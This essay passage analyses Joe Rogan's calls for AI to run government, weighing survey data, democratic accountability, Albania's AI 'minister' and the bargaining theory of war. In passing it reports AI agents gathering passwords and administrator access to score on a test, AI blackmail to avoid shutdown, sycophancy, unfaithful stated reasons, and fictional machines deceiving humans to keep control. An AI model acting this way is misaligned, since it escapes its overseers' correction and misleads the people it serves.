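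Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan*, the source for these quotations, treats Rogan's line about not being able to wait as a joke. His later promise that "President Perplexity" would run the country "fairly and balanced" also sounds like a joke, because it echoes an old Fox News slogan. But his anger seems to have been real. He asked Smith whether any part of government was not corrupt, and mentioned members of Congress who trade shares on inside information.

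On 3 April Rogan's guests were the film-maker Luigi Vendittelli and Bob Lazar, who says he once worked on alien spacecraft at a secret site near Area 51. A little over an hour in, the conversation turned from the Iran war to humans as territorial primates with weapons of mass destruction, and then to AI taking control of resources and governments. Lazar answered that this was *Colossus*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer seizes power. The transcript doesn't identify the speakers, so the remark about primates could be Vendittelli's, but it sounds like Rogan, who had told McConaughey that people across the world are "pretty murderous". Rogan also said in the episode that people were "making a digital god", according to Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*.

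In May Rogan suggested a more modest role for AI. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, had called for mandatory national service. Mediaite's *Joe Rogan Sounds Off on Call to Bring Back the Draft* quotes Rogan asking why the company didn't find a way to use its technology "so there's no more wars". People would still be in charge, with AI as one of their tools.

By September he was again talking about handing over decisions, telling the physicist Carlo Rovelli that he hoped people would eventually "farm off" government work to AI, including relations with other countries. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, reports that Rogan asked listeners to imagine all international conflicts ending at once because AI governed the use of weapons. He said he knew this terrified people, but asked them to think of the disasters that human rule had caused. He also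 admitted that the prospect of AI taking over the world was "horrifying".

Rogan didn't say he wanted an AI government until the Iran war had begun, which suggests that the war mattered more to him than any advance in the technology. But a handful of remarks from hundreds of hours of talk is weak evidence for that, and he had already found the idea attractive in 2024. He has not offered a plan or said which system would govern, who would install it or what would happen to Congress.

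### Was Perplexity paying?

The notes for the Dave Smith episode, *#2474* (2026), invite listeners to download Perplexity's app or use a web link that ends in "rogan". The invitation is next to links for the tax software TurboTax and the phone company Visible, just before a line about "ad choices". It also appears in the notes for *#2466* (2026), from two weeks earlier, but neither set of notes states that Perplexity paid for it.

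It very probably did. The notes for the McConaughey episode include a similar personal link for the betting company DraftKings, with "Sponsored by DK" in the small print. A company that gives a podcaster his own link usually wants to count the customers he brings in.

If Perplexity was a sponsor, Rogan was joking about making an advertiser's product president. He had told Roman Yampolskiy in 2025 that people's opinions of AI depend on how much money they have in it, and listeners could fairly apply that to him. An advertising deal could easily explain why Perplexity's tool was on the screen, and so why he thought of that name. But it wouldn't explain much about why he says AI should govern, because he had described nearly the same government in 2024 without naming any product. A sponsor would also be unlikely to ask him to call AI a threat to humanity, as he often does.

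### The argument from corruption

Rogan has never set out his case in order, but his remarks to Foster and Kisin, Smith and Rovelli fit together as an argument with three premises:

1. Governments are corrupt and fight needless wars because the people who run them are greedy, vain and hungry for power.
2. An AI system has no such appetites.
3. A ruler without those appetites would govern better than people do.

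If all three are true, AI should take over government, or at least there is a strong case for it.

**Corruption comes from human appetites.** This is partly right, since people take bribes because they want something. But people want money and status everywhere, while corruption varies widely between countries. On Transparency International's 2024 index of perceived corruption in the public sector, where 100 means very clean, Denmark scored 90 and South Sudan 8. Danes are surely not that much less greedy, but they have courts, auditors and newspapers that make corruption risky.

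The economist Robert Klitgaard put this into a well-known rule of thumb in *Controlling Corruption* (1988):

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

By Klitgaard's formula, officials are most likely to be corrupt when they alone can grant something, when they can decide freely who gets it, and when nobody checks on them. The formula leaves out greed because Klitgaard takes it for granted. An AI system that ran the whole government would have a complete monopoly and wide discretion, and it would answer to nobody unless people kept some power over it. Rogan could reply that none of this matters if the ruler has no use for a bribe, but that reply depends heavily on whether AI really lacks appetites.

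His explanation of war has a similar gap. He told Marcus King, his guest in the May episode, that no American war since 1945 had made sense. Even if he is right, leaders can start a senseless war out of fear, bad information or loyalty to an ally, and a machine could act on bad information too.

**AI has no appetites.** A language model has no bank account and no relatives to appoint to office. Rogan also listed the need for approval, which is harder to rule out. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users so much that it praised bad ideas. Its training had made it act this way, and the same behaviour in government would harm citizens whether or not the model felt any need for approval.

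An AI could likewise seek power because it helps with other goals. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and administrator access during the Hugging Face break-in because these seemed useful for getting a test score. A system that governed a country would have much larger aims, and money, weapons and control of the news would be useful for nearly all of them. Rogan himself has repeated evidence against his premise, including the warning, reported by Lebanon24, that AI may blackmail people to avoid being shut down, which would be like a president using blackmail to stay in office.

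Engineers may learn to train such behaviour out, but the premise would then be true only of some future system, and someone would have to test that system before giving it control of an army. The system would also have owners. Perplexity is a private company with investors, so a "President Perplexity" would depend on a firm that has the usual reasons to want money and influence.

**A ruler without appetites would govern well.** Plato made a similar argument in the *Republic* about 2,400 years ago. His rulers own almost nothing and may not handle gold or silver, so that they have little to gain from office. But he thought a ruler also had to know what is good, so he wanted them to study and serve until the age of fifty.

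Rogan gave a counterexample less than half an hour before he described his AI government. He told Foster and Kisin that a corporation is a sociopath, because it must keep growing and do whatever makes the most money for its shareholders. The people inside it may be greedy, but the company feels no lust or envy. On his account, it does harm by pursuing one aim and ignoring everything else, and an AI system could do the same.

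Rogan's worry about Trump's age raises a similar problem. If a president is dangerous because he has perhaps ten years left and little to lose, a machine with no life, children or reputation to lose should be more dangerous. Even if the machine were still running in fifty years, when the consequences arrive, that would make it safer only if it cared about them, and caring would require something like an appetite.

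Rogan and Smith also compared AI with the governments people have now, which is a lower standard than perfection. Smith doubted that AI could do much worse, but he went on to set the condition that it value human life, and a ruler that did not would be worse than almost any government. Human governments have fought many wars since 1945, but they have not used nuclear weapons again. Rogan also told McConaughey that violent crime was falling across the world and that people were "way more evolved culturally" than any earlier civilisation, and the changes he described happened under human government.

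### Who would choose its aims?

The joke about crime in the *Triggernometry* episode raises a serious objection to government by AI. Suppose people tell an AI government to reduce violent crime to zero and give it no other instruction. It can do this by making people less violent, which is slow and difficult, or by reducing the number of people who are free to commit crimes. Kisin suggested putting all the men in prison. In Rogan's version, the machine kills everybody, which would reduce crime to exactly zero.

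Programmers could forbid both methods, but they would also have to foresee every other unacceptable shortcut or keep the power to correct the system later. Researchers who worry about loss of control have made this point for decades. A machine without greed can still go wrong this way, because it follows its instruction and takes nothing else into account.

Smith's condition is meant to prevent this, but his wording leaves the decision with the machine. He said AI government would be fine as long as it *determines* that human life is valuable, as though it could discover this as a fact. Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that facts alone can settle what anyone ought to value. On that view, a system could know everything about people and still have no reason to keep them alive, unless its makers had given it one. Other philosophers think that moral truths exist and that a superior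 mind would find them. Even if they are right, the system might not act on those truths, just as people often fail to do what they know is right.

Somebody would therefore have to choose the aims, and people disagree about aims. Rogan called his ideal government objective, but he wanted it to give people equal shares in natural resources, which is a heavily disputed policy. A computer could calculate the shares but couldn't settle whether they ought to be equal. In Texas, where Rogan lives, private landowners hold much of the oil and gas under their land and would regard his policy as theft. Alaska has come closer to what he wants by paying its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Alaskans did this by changing their constitution and passing laws, and they still argue about the size of the payment.

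### Who could remove it?

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants more human control over AI, told Fox News Digital that AI has no soul, no conscience and no accountability to the American people. The lack of accountability is a much better objection than the other two, which won't persuade Rogan because he thinks human leaders have governed badly.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "who should rule?" the central question of politics. He thought people should instead ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. His answer was democracy, which he valued more for letting people remove bad leaders without bloodshed than for choosing wise ones.

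A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether voters can dismiss an AI ruler. Call the value of ordinary human government zero. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI ruler would be better, worth +1 a year, and a 10% chance that it would be terrible, worth −10 a year. If voters can dismiss a terrible one after four years and go back to human government, the expected value over a century is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40, or +86. If nobody can dismiss it, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. On these numbers, the AI would be well worth trying if voters could remove it, but a bad choice as a permanent ruler.

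Rogan seems to understand this when he talks about people. He told Foster and Kisin that groups with massive control over everything never want to give any of it up. Foster said that people who live on government payments can't risk challenging the government, and Rogan agreed that they would have "no leverage". An AI government that ran the economy would put the whole population in that position. Rogan has also described elections working as Popper said they should. In an episode released on 1 December 2026, he said Republicans had lost the midterms because Trump had broken his promises, so voters were sick of the war and voted for change, as quoted in RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Slams the Brakes on Potential Presidential Run* (2026).

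An AI government with an off switch would avoid the worst of this, but whoever controlled the switch would have final authority. If that were Congress, the greed Rogan complains about would influence government again, because members of Congress would decide when to overrule the AI. There would be no remedy for a bad AI if nobody controlled the switch.

A limited version of his idea avoids some of the difficulty. Legislators in many countries let central bankers set interest rates, because politicians facing an election are tempted to make borrowing too cheap. The legislators still set the central bank's goals and appoint its governors for fixed terms, and they can take the power back by passing a new law. "Farming off" particular tasks to AI on similar terms would answer part of Rogan's complaint about self-interest. According to Scribner, the US government already uses AI in military operations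 and policymaking, with people accountable in the chain of command. But Rogan most wants to hand over decisions about war, which are a bad place to start because no later law can reverse a nuclear strike.

### Does Rogan contradict himself?

Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan Keeps Sharing Contradictory Takes On AI* accuses him of holding three mutually exclusive positions within minutes in the Lazar episode, often without seeming to notice. His statements in the autumn also seem contradictory, but they may express hope and dread about the same event. Less than two weeks after news of his "crazy hope", he said that people were in trouble, and in November he warned that AI would have absolute control over them. A system that ran governments and decided when countries could use their weapons would have close to absolute control. On this reading, Rogan expresses hope when he is more annoyed with politicians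 and dread when he is more annoyed with AI companies.

Rogan does sometimes notice the tension. He once told Rovelli that AI rule was both his hope and horrifying. A kinder reading is that the hope and the fear both come from distrust of the people in charge. Someone who thinks greedy people run everything will expect them to build AI recklessly, and may also be drawn to a ruler who isn't one of them. Rogan's other remarks fit this reading. In December he called politics "a dirty business" and said he no longer wanted politicians on his show. In the Tallent episode, according to the Ukrainian news site TSN, he urged people to become more self-reliant and grow their own food, which is advice for people who don't expect any large institution to look after them.

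He also appears to think that nobody has a choice. He told Foster and Kisin that the technologists he talks to all consider this future inevitable, and by November he thought it was too late to stop AI from taking over society. People who believe that AI will rule anyway can dread it and still hope that it rules well.

Distrust explains Rogan's motives better than confusion does, because it accounts for both his alarm and his enthusiasm. But it doesn't support his proposal. If greedy people build the AI and keep control of it, it will serve their greed. If they lose control of it, as Rogan fears, nobody can be sure that it will value human life. AI government could work as he hopes only if trustworthy people built the system and held it to its purpose, and Rogan says he can't find such people in any part of government.

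## Would people accept being governed by AI?

Many people besides Rogan like the idea of AI government. In surveys since 2019, between a fifth and a half of respondents have agreed to some version of it. Most of them probably want to give AI less power than the headlines suggest. When people can choose an AI that helps them decide, hardly anyone prefers one that decides for them. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but the prime minister remains responsible for the system.

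### What the surveys found

In January 2019, a quarter of 2,500 European adults polled by IE University in Spain preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). In the university's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. In its *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), 21% said they would trust an app that knew their political opinions to vote for them.

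Americans are less receptive to AI in government. Pew found that 60% opposed giving AI a role in deciding how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). But Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that 41% of likely voters under 40 would let an advanced AI control most public policy. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, also asks about government in its Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys across dozens of countries.

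| Survey | Respondents | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum on IE's poll, January 2019 | 2,500 European adults | AI makes policy decisions instead of politicians | 25% for |
| IE University, January 2021 | 2,769 adults in 11 countries, nine of them European | Fewer members of parliament, with an algorithm in their seats | 51% of Europeans for |
| IE University, 2024 | Adults in ten European countries | An app votes for you | 21% for, 79% against |
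| Axios on Pew's poll, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults, probability panel | AI has a role in deciding how to govern the country | 60% against |
| Rasmussen Reports, October–November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | AI controls most public policy decisions | 41% for, 49% against |
| Collective Intelligence Project, round 9 | 1,103 people in 69 countries, not representative | AI makes community decisions for you | 4% chose this |

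Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) has the best sample, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. Its question about government was also the mildest, since a "role" for AI could mean very little, yet most people still objected. In the same survey, 74% wanted AI to help forecast the weather and 70% wanted it to help detect financial crime, so people were not simply hostile to AI.

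Support for the algorithm in IE's 2021 survey varied widely by country. In Europe it was 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy, 56% in Estonia and 31% in Britain. Outside Europe it was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. The survey had about 250 respondents per country. Even in a random sample of that size, each figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so Spain and Britain clearly differ but Italy and Estonia may not.

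### What did people think they were agreeing to?

IE's 2021 survey question combined two proposals, "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving their seats to an algorithm. Many voters like the first idea without the second. In an Italian referendum four months before the survey, for example, about 70% of voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600.

Respondents were also told in the question that the algorithm would use their data "to maximise your interests". A legislature has to settle conflicts between people's interests, and an algorithm that maximised a tenant's interests would often harm the landlord's. Respondents had no "don't know" option. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour.

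Another answer in the same survey suggests that much of the support was shallow. Only about a third of Europeans preferred AI to a civil servant for a decision on their welfare payments or visa. At least one respondent in six must therefore have wanted an algorithm in parliament but not in charge of their own case. These views can be consistent, since human members could outvote an algorithm that held a few seats. But wanting that falls well short of wanting AI government, and even further short of the headline on IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

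Rasmussen reminded people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, then asked them to assume that AI "continues to improve". It didn't specify who would own the system or whether voters could remove it. Even so, more young voters opposed the plan than supported it. They were even more reluctant to let AI determine people's constitutional rights (36% for, 56% against) or control the world's largest armed forces to reduce deaths in war (35% for, 56% against).

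The best-known figures come from the fourth Global Dialogue, held in May 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) instead states that 58% trust chatbots *more than* their representatives. That doesn't follow from the first result, because some of the 58% may trust both and trust their representatives more. The 58% and 28% figures show only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and did not trust officials.

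People may also have had different kinds of service in mind. A chatbot that helps write a letter serves one user and has no power over anyone else, so trusting it to do that well is different from trusting it to set taxes.

In the same round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government's representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes this view to "the global public", although most participants did not agree with it. The share was about the same in round 9 (36.6%), when the organisers also asked what people wanted. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf and 8.4% wanted another person to do so, while 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. When asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than people, 65.8% still said it should never decide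 the rules everyone lives under.

Roughly a third of these people think AI could govern better, but hardly any of them want it to. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. Their refusal is more significant because younger adults were the most favourable to algorithms in IE's surveys. But the question made the alternative to AI rule sound better than it is, since voters in a national election don't make the decisions themselves. A fairer test would have asked people to choose between AI and the politicians they have.

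### Does distrust of politicians explain the support?

The people behind these surveys link support for AI rule to disillusionment with the current system. Diego Rubio, who directed IE's centre in 2019, said the preference for AI "probably relates" to growing mistrust of governments, as quoted by TechCentral. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank that sponsored the Rasmussen poll, told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters felt the system was failing them. These are interpretations that cannot be tested with these polls.

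Distrust of government alone doesn't lead people to accept rule by AI. In May 2024, only 22% of Americans told Pew that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. If that was still roughly true a year later, at least 38% of adults both lacked that trust and opposed a role for AI in governing (78% + 60% − 100%). China doesn't fit the theory well either. Support for algorithmic legislators was highest there, but Chinese respondents regularly report some of the highest trust in government in the world. Some of them may not feel free to answer otherwise.

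Corruption does seem to matter. In IE's 2021 survey, both Europeans and Americans said ending corruption would most improve their belief in democracy, and Europeans ranked electing a strong leader last. Rogan also complains about corruption. But people who want honest politicians don't necessarily want to replace politicians altogether, and might well be satisfied with honest ones.

A survey experiment could test whether distrust produces some of the support for AI government. Half the respondents would first read about a bribery case, and higher support in that half would be good evidence that it does.

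### Advising, deciding under a signature, and ruling

An AI system can advise an official, who then makes the decision. It can also make the decision itself, with an official approving it or taking legal responsibility for it. It governs only when its decisions bind people and no official can overrule them.

IE's 2024 survey asked Europeans whether six public tasks should be done by AI alone, by AI with human supervision, or without AI.

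| Task | AI alone | AI with supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to work | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Fewer than a quarter accepted unsupervised AI for any task, and support was lowest where a mistake could take away someone's freedom. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 people judge EU policy made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Respondents also tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They considered the process and its results equally sound whether politicians decided alone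 or with AI, but thought politicians alone left more room for citizens to take part.

Advice is less harmless than it sounds. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area gets a selection, and may never learn what it left out. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The British MP Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues who use ChatGPT for their speeches, warning them not to outsource their judgement, according to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*

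Human approval can also become a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. An official who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day has little time to question any of them. She also has more to explain if she rejects a correct one than if she accepts a wrong one. The supervision that Europeans want may therefore protect them less than they assume.

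### Albania's "minister" and two candidates

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped Albanians use the state's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for AI and promised that it would end corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution doesn't provide for a minister who isn't a person, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

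Legally, then, Diella at most makes decisions that a human signs, and its title is little indication of how many tenders it actually settles. In October Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. These would only advise the members, by following debates and suggesting replies.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) presents Diella as a sign that the gap in trust between chatbots and politicians is "no longer just theoretical". But Rama appointed Diella, and no Albanian voted for it, so the case is better evidence of what he thought would look good than of what the public wanted. It also shows that an AI official is still exposed to the problems of the people around it. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders. According to AlgorithmWatch, an actress is suing because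 she says the government used her likeness for Diella without her consent.

In 2024, voters in Britain and Wyoming could vote for AI-based candidates. In July the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would discuss policy with residents at any hour and draft policies from their opinions. Local volunteers would decide which policies to approve, and Endacott would vote accordingly in the House of Commons. He received 179 votes and came last.

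Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that VIC, a bot he had built on ChatGPT, would make all the decisions while he attended meetings and signed the papers. OpenAI shut down the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, which showed that an AI mayor would depend on a company that could shut it down at any time. Miller built another bot, and in the August primary he won 327 votes, about 3%.

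Both men were little-known candidates without a major party behind them, and such candidates usually lose badly, so neither result is a good test of support for AI rule. Still, both men fell short of the third of the vote that polls might have suggested.

### Would a machine decide better?

The theoretical case for AI government extends an old argument for rule by experts. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He favours epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. If an AI system knew more than any person about economics, medicine and law, the same reasoning would support giving it power.

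Defenders of democracy can also appeal to accuracy, because many moderately informed people may outperform one expert. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 1,001 such voters, each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, more often than an AI that is right in 95% of cases.

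By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, but they hear the same news and increasingly ask the same few chatbots. Running a thousand copies of one model would not help, because they would mostly make the same mistakes. Condorcet also assumed that there is a right answer. There is one to whether a bridge will stand, but people may disagree about how much to tax the rich to help the poor even after they have agreed on every fact.

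The philosopher John Danaher applied this debate to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using a term for rule by algorithm that the sociologist A. Aneesh had introduced. Danaher accepts that algorithms may reach better decisions. But he argues that a legitimate process must also let people take part in it and understand it, and that the systems with the best results may be the hardest to understand. He considers keeping algorithms out of some decisions, which would mean giving up better results, and making the systems easier to review. He doubts that either will work without a serious loss.

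### Consent, reasons and blame

David Estlund, whose work Danaher builds on, stated the consent objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know better than her patient what the patient needs, but she still can't operate without permission. Most people seem to share this intuition. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of 3,010 European adults preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI.

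Supporters of AI rule can reply that nobody individually consents to a democratic government either. People are born under it and must obey laws they voted against. But they do have an equal vote and another chance at the next election, and a permanent AI ruler would take away both. Even if a majority voted to install one, that vote would also bind people too young to take part. This objection would largely not apply to a system that voters could dismiss.

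In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI (Verasight, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 2026). In IE's 2024 survey, 86% of Europeans wanted their government to ask citizens before using AI in public services, and 61% thought it didn't use AI there or didn't know whether it did.

People need to know the reasons for a decision to appeal against it. A language model will readily give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions and justified their choices with arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Politicians hide their reasons too, but a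 court or an inquiry can at least question them under oath and read their emails.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how accountability can fail even with a very simple algorithm. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records, spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then had no income and claimed benefits for the next six. The calculation would assume they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so they would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits and would receive a demand for repayment. Staff had previously checked such cases, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong.

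Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it ended in 2019. A royal commission later questioned ministers and officials in public and identified who had ignored warnings about the scheme's legality. This was possible because people had designed the scheme and other people could compel them to answer. Under an AI government, such an inquiry would need permission from the AI it was investigating, unless a human institution could still overrule that AI.

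### Lepore's "artificial state"

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore thinks rule by machine has already begun, without anyone voting for it. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) traces the long history of fantasies about such rule. In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, she defined the artificial state as government by machine and said it arose largely by accident during the 19th and 20th centuries. In this century, she argues, a few men running huge corporations have been trying on purpose to replace liberal democracies with their own rule. The public sphere is the part most fully in place, with citizens now arguing on platforms these men own.

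Lepore finds a forerunner in the technocracy movement, which was popular in the United States and Canada in the early 1930s. Technocrats wanted scientists and engineers to run society, with no elections, politicians, banks or money. People would have numbers instead of names, and the engineers would distribute goods to everyone. Canada later outlawed the movement. Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, had been its national chairman there, and she treats him as a link between technocracy and the manifestos of Silicon Valley.

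The family connection is weak evidence, since Haldeman died when Musk was two and people often reject their grandparents' politics. Her account of motives is also open to dispute. Andreessen, one of the men she names, says AI gives ordinary individuals abilities that once required a team, which would spread power rather than concentrate it. Owning the place where people argue also does not give anyone the power to make law. Governments that voters can remove can still fine these companies or break them up.

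Her history is a stronger objection to Rogan's version of the idea. The technocrats also promised to get rid of self-interested politicians and base decisions on impartial knowledge. Their plan would have put engineers in charge, with no elections to vote them out.

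## Could rule by AI prevent war?

An AI system could help prevent some wars without ruling anyone, for instance by checking each side's claims about its own strength. To prevent every war, it would need more force than any country or alliance, so nobody could resist it. Language models have behaved alarmingly in simulated nuclear crises, though less so than the "98 percent" figure attributed to Joe Rogan suggests. But each model in those simulations led one side and was trying to win, which is a different task from keeping the peace between two sides.

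### Peacekeeping machines in fiction and philosophy

The best argument for Rogan's idea is an analogy with peace inside a country. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence rarely fight, because a court can settle the quarrel and the police are stronger than either of them. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people escape constant fear of violence only by submitting to a common power. Countries have no such power above them, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. They have never agreed on a world government, partly because its rulers might favour their own countries. In theory, an AI system would have no home country to favour.

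Isaac Asimov imagined machine rule preventing war in his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four Machines manage the world's economy so well that nobody has a reason to fight. The Machines deliberately make small errors in their plans so that opponents of machine rule lose their jobs and influence. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would be harmed if the Machines lost control.

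In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space says that several planets have given robots absolute power to punish aggression and cannot take it back. These robots have a much narrower job than Asimov's Machines, because each planet still runs its own affairs. But they will destroy Earth if humans carry their violence into space.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which came up in Rogan's episode with Bob Lazar, is the pessimistic version. In the film, the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, which links up with its Soviet counterpart. Colossus prevents war between the superpowers, as its makers asked, but it fires a missile when the two governments cut the link and later blows up two more in their silos to punish an attempt to disarm it.

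In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, as long as it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom thinks a singleton could end wars and arms races, but he concedes that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

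### Why do countries fight when a deal would cost less?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they so often fail to reach one.

Suppose countries A and B both want a province worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. On average, A would get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B would get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives A more than 50 but less than 70. This range is 20 wide because the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20, so a more destructive war would widen it.

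Fearon found three obstacles that can stop rational leaders from settling within that range.

The first is hidden information. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. With the weapon, A would get 70 from a war and B only 10. B could offer A 70, which A would accept with or without the weapon, and keep 30. If B offered 50 instead, it would keep 50 if A has no weapon but have to fight if A has one, for an average of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38. So B does better on average by offering 50 and accepting a 30% risk of war. A can't solve this by announcing the weapon, because it would say the same if it had none, and proving that the weapon exists might help B counter it.

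Promises that cannot be trusted are harder to deal with. Suppose A is growing and will have a 90% chance of winning in ten years. War would then be worth 80 to A, so B could keep at most 20. If most of the province's value lies in the future, B does better to fight now for an expected 30. A could promise to leave B 35 permanently and keep 65, which both would prefer to fighting today. But nothing would make A keep that promise once it could get 80 by breaking it.

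An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. If A would win 80% of the time by attacking first, and B would win 60% of the time if it did, a surprise attack is worth 70 to A and 50 to B. No division of 100 can give them both that much.

Finally, some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because countries can usually offer compensation or take turns.

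Rogan blames war on the greed and vanity of leaders, which Fearon deliberately set aside but which are easy to add. If A's leader expects a victory parade worth 15 to him and bears none of the war's costs, he values war at 75, which is more than B would ever concede. An AI system that counted the costs properly would avoid this obstacle, but it would still face the others, because they arise even between sensible leaders.

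### What could an arbiter do without an army?

| Obstacle | What a trusted AI arbiter could do without force | What would still need force |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | Inspect both sides in confidence and propose a division without revealing secrets | Gaining entry if one side refuses |
| Promises that cannot be trusted | Give early warning that one side is preparing to break its word | Making a broken promise cost more than it gains |
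| Advantage in striking first | Watch both armies so that neither can surprise the other | Stopping an attack that has begun |
| A prize that cannot be divided | Work out compensation or hold a fair draw | Making the loser of the draw accept it |

An AI system might inspect weapons better than people could. One country could show its secret weapon to the system, which would report only what a fair settlement would be and delete everything else. Neither country would trust a human inspector to forget what they had seen. But both would have to be sure that the system was neutral and that nobody had tampered with it.

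How much force an arbiter needs depends on the country it has to restrain. In the example of the growing power, the arbiter has to raise A's losses from war from 10 to more than 25, because at 25 A would get 65 from war (90 − 25), the same as it gets by keeping its promise. Sanctions might be enough to deter a small country, but probably not a nuclear superpower defending something it regards as vital. A superpower could also attack the arbiter's computers. An arbiter that had to restrain every country would need overwhelming force.

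A dispute between Argentina and Chile shows how much a trusted mediator can achieve without force. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands near Cape Horn in a ruling that was supposed to be binding. Argentina's military government rejected it and prepared to invade in December 1978. Pope John Paul II, whom both Catholic countries respected, offered to mediate, and Argentina called off the attack. But it didn't sign a treaty until 1984, after it had lost the Falklands War and its generals had fallen from power.

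### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put language models in the place of national leaders, though they have not built an AI arbiter. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack over 14 turns. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes, according to a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The worst was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. Its output gave a wish for world peace as the reason for some of its aggressive actions.

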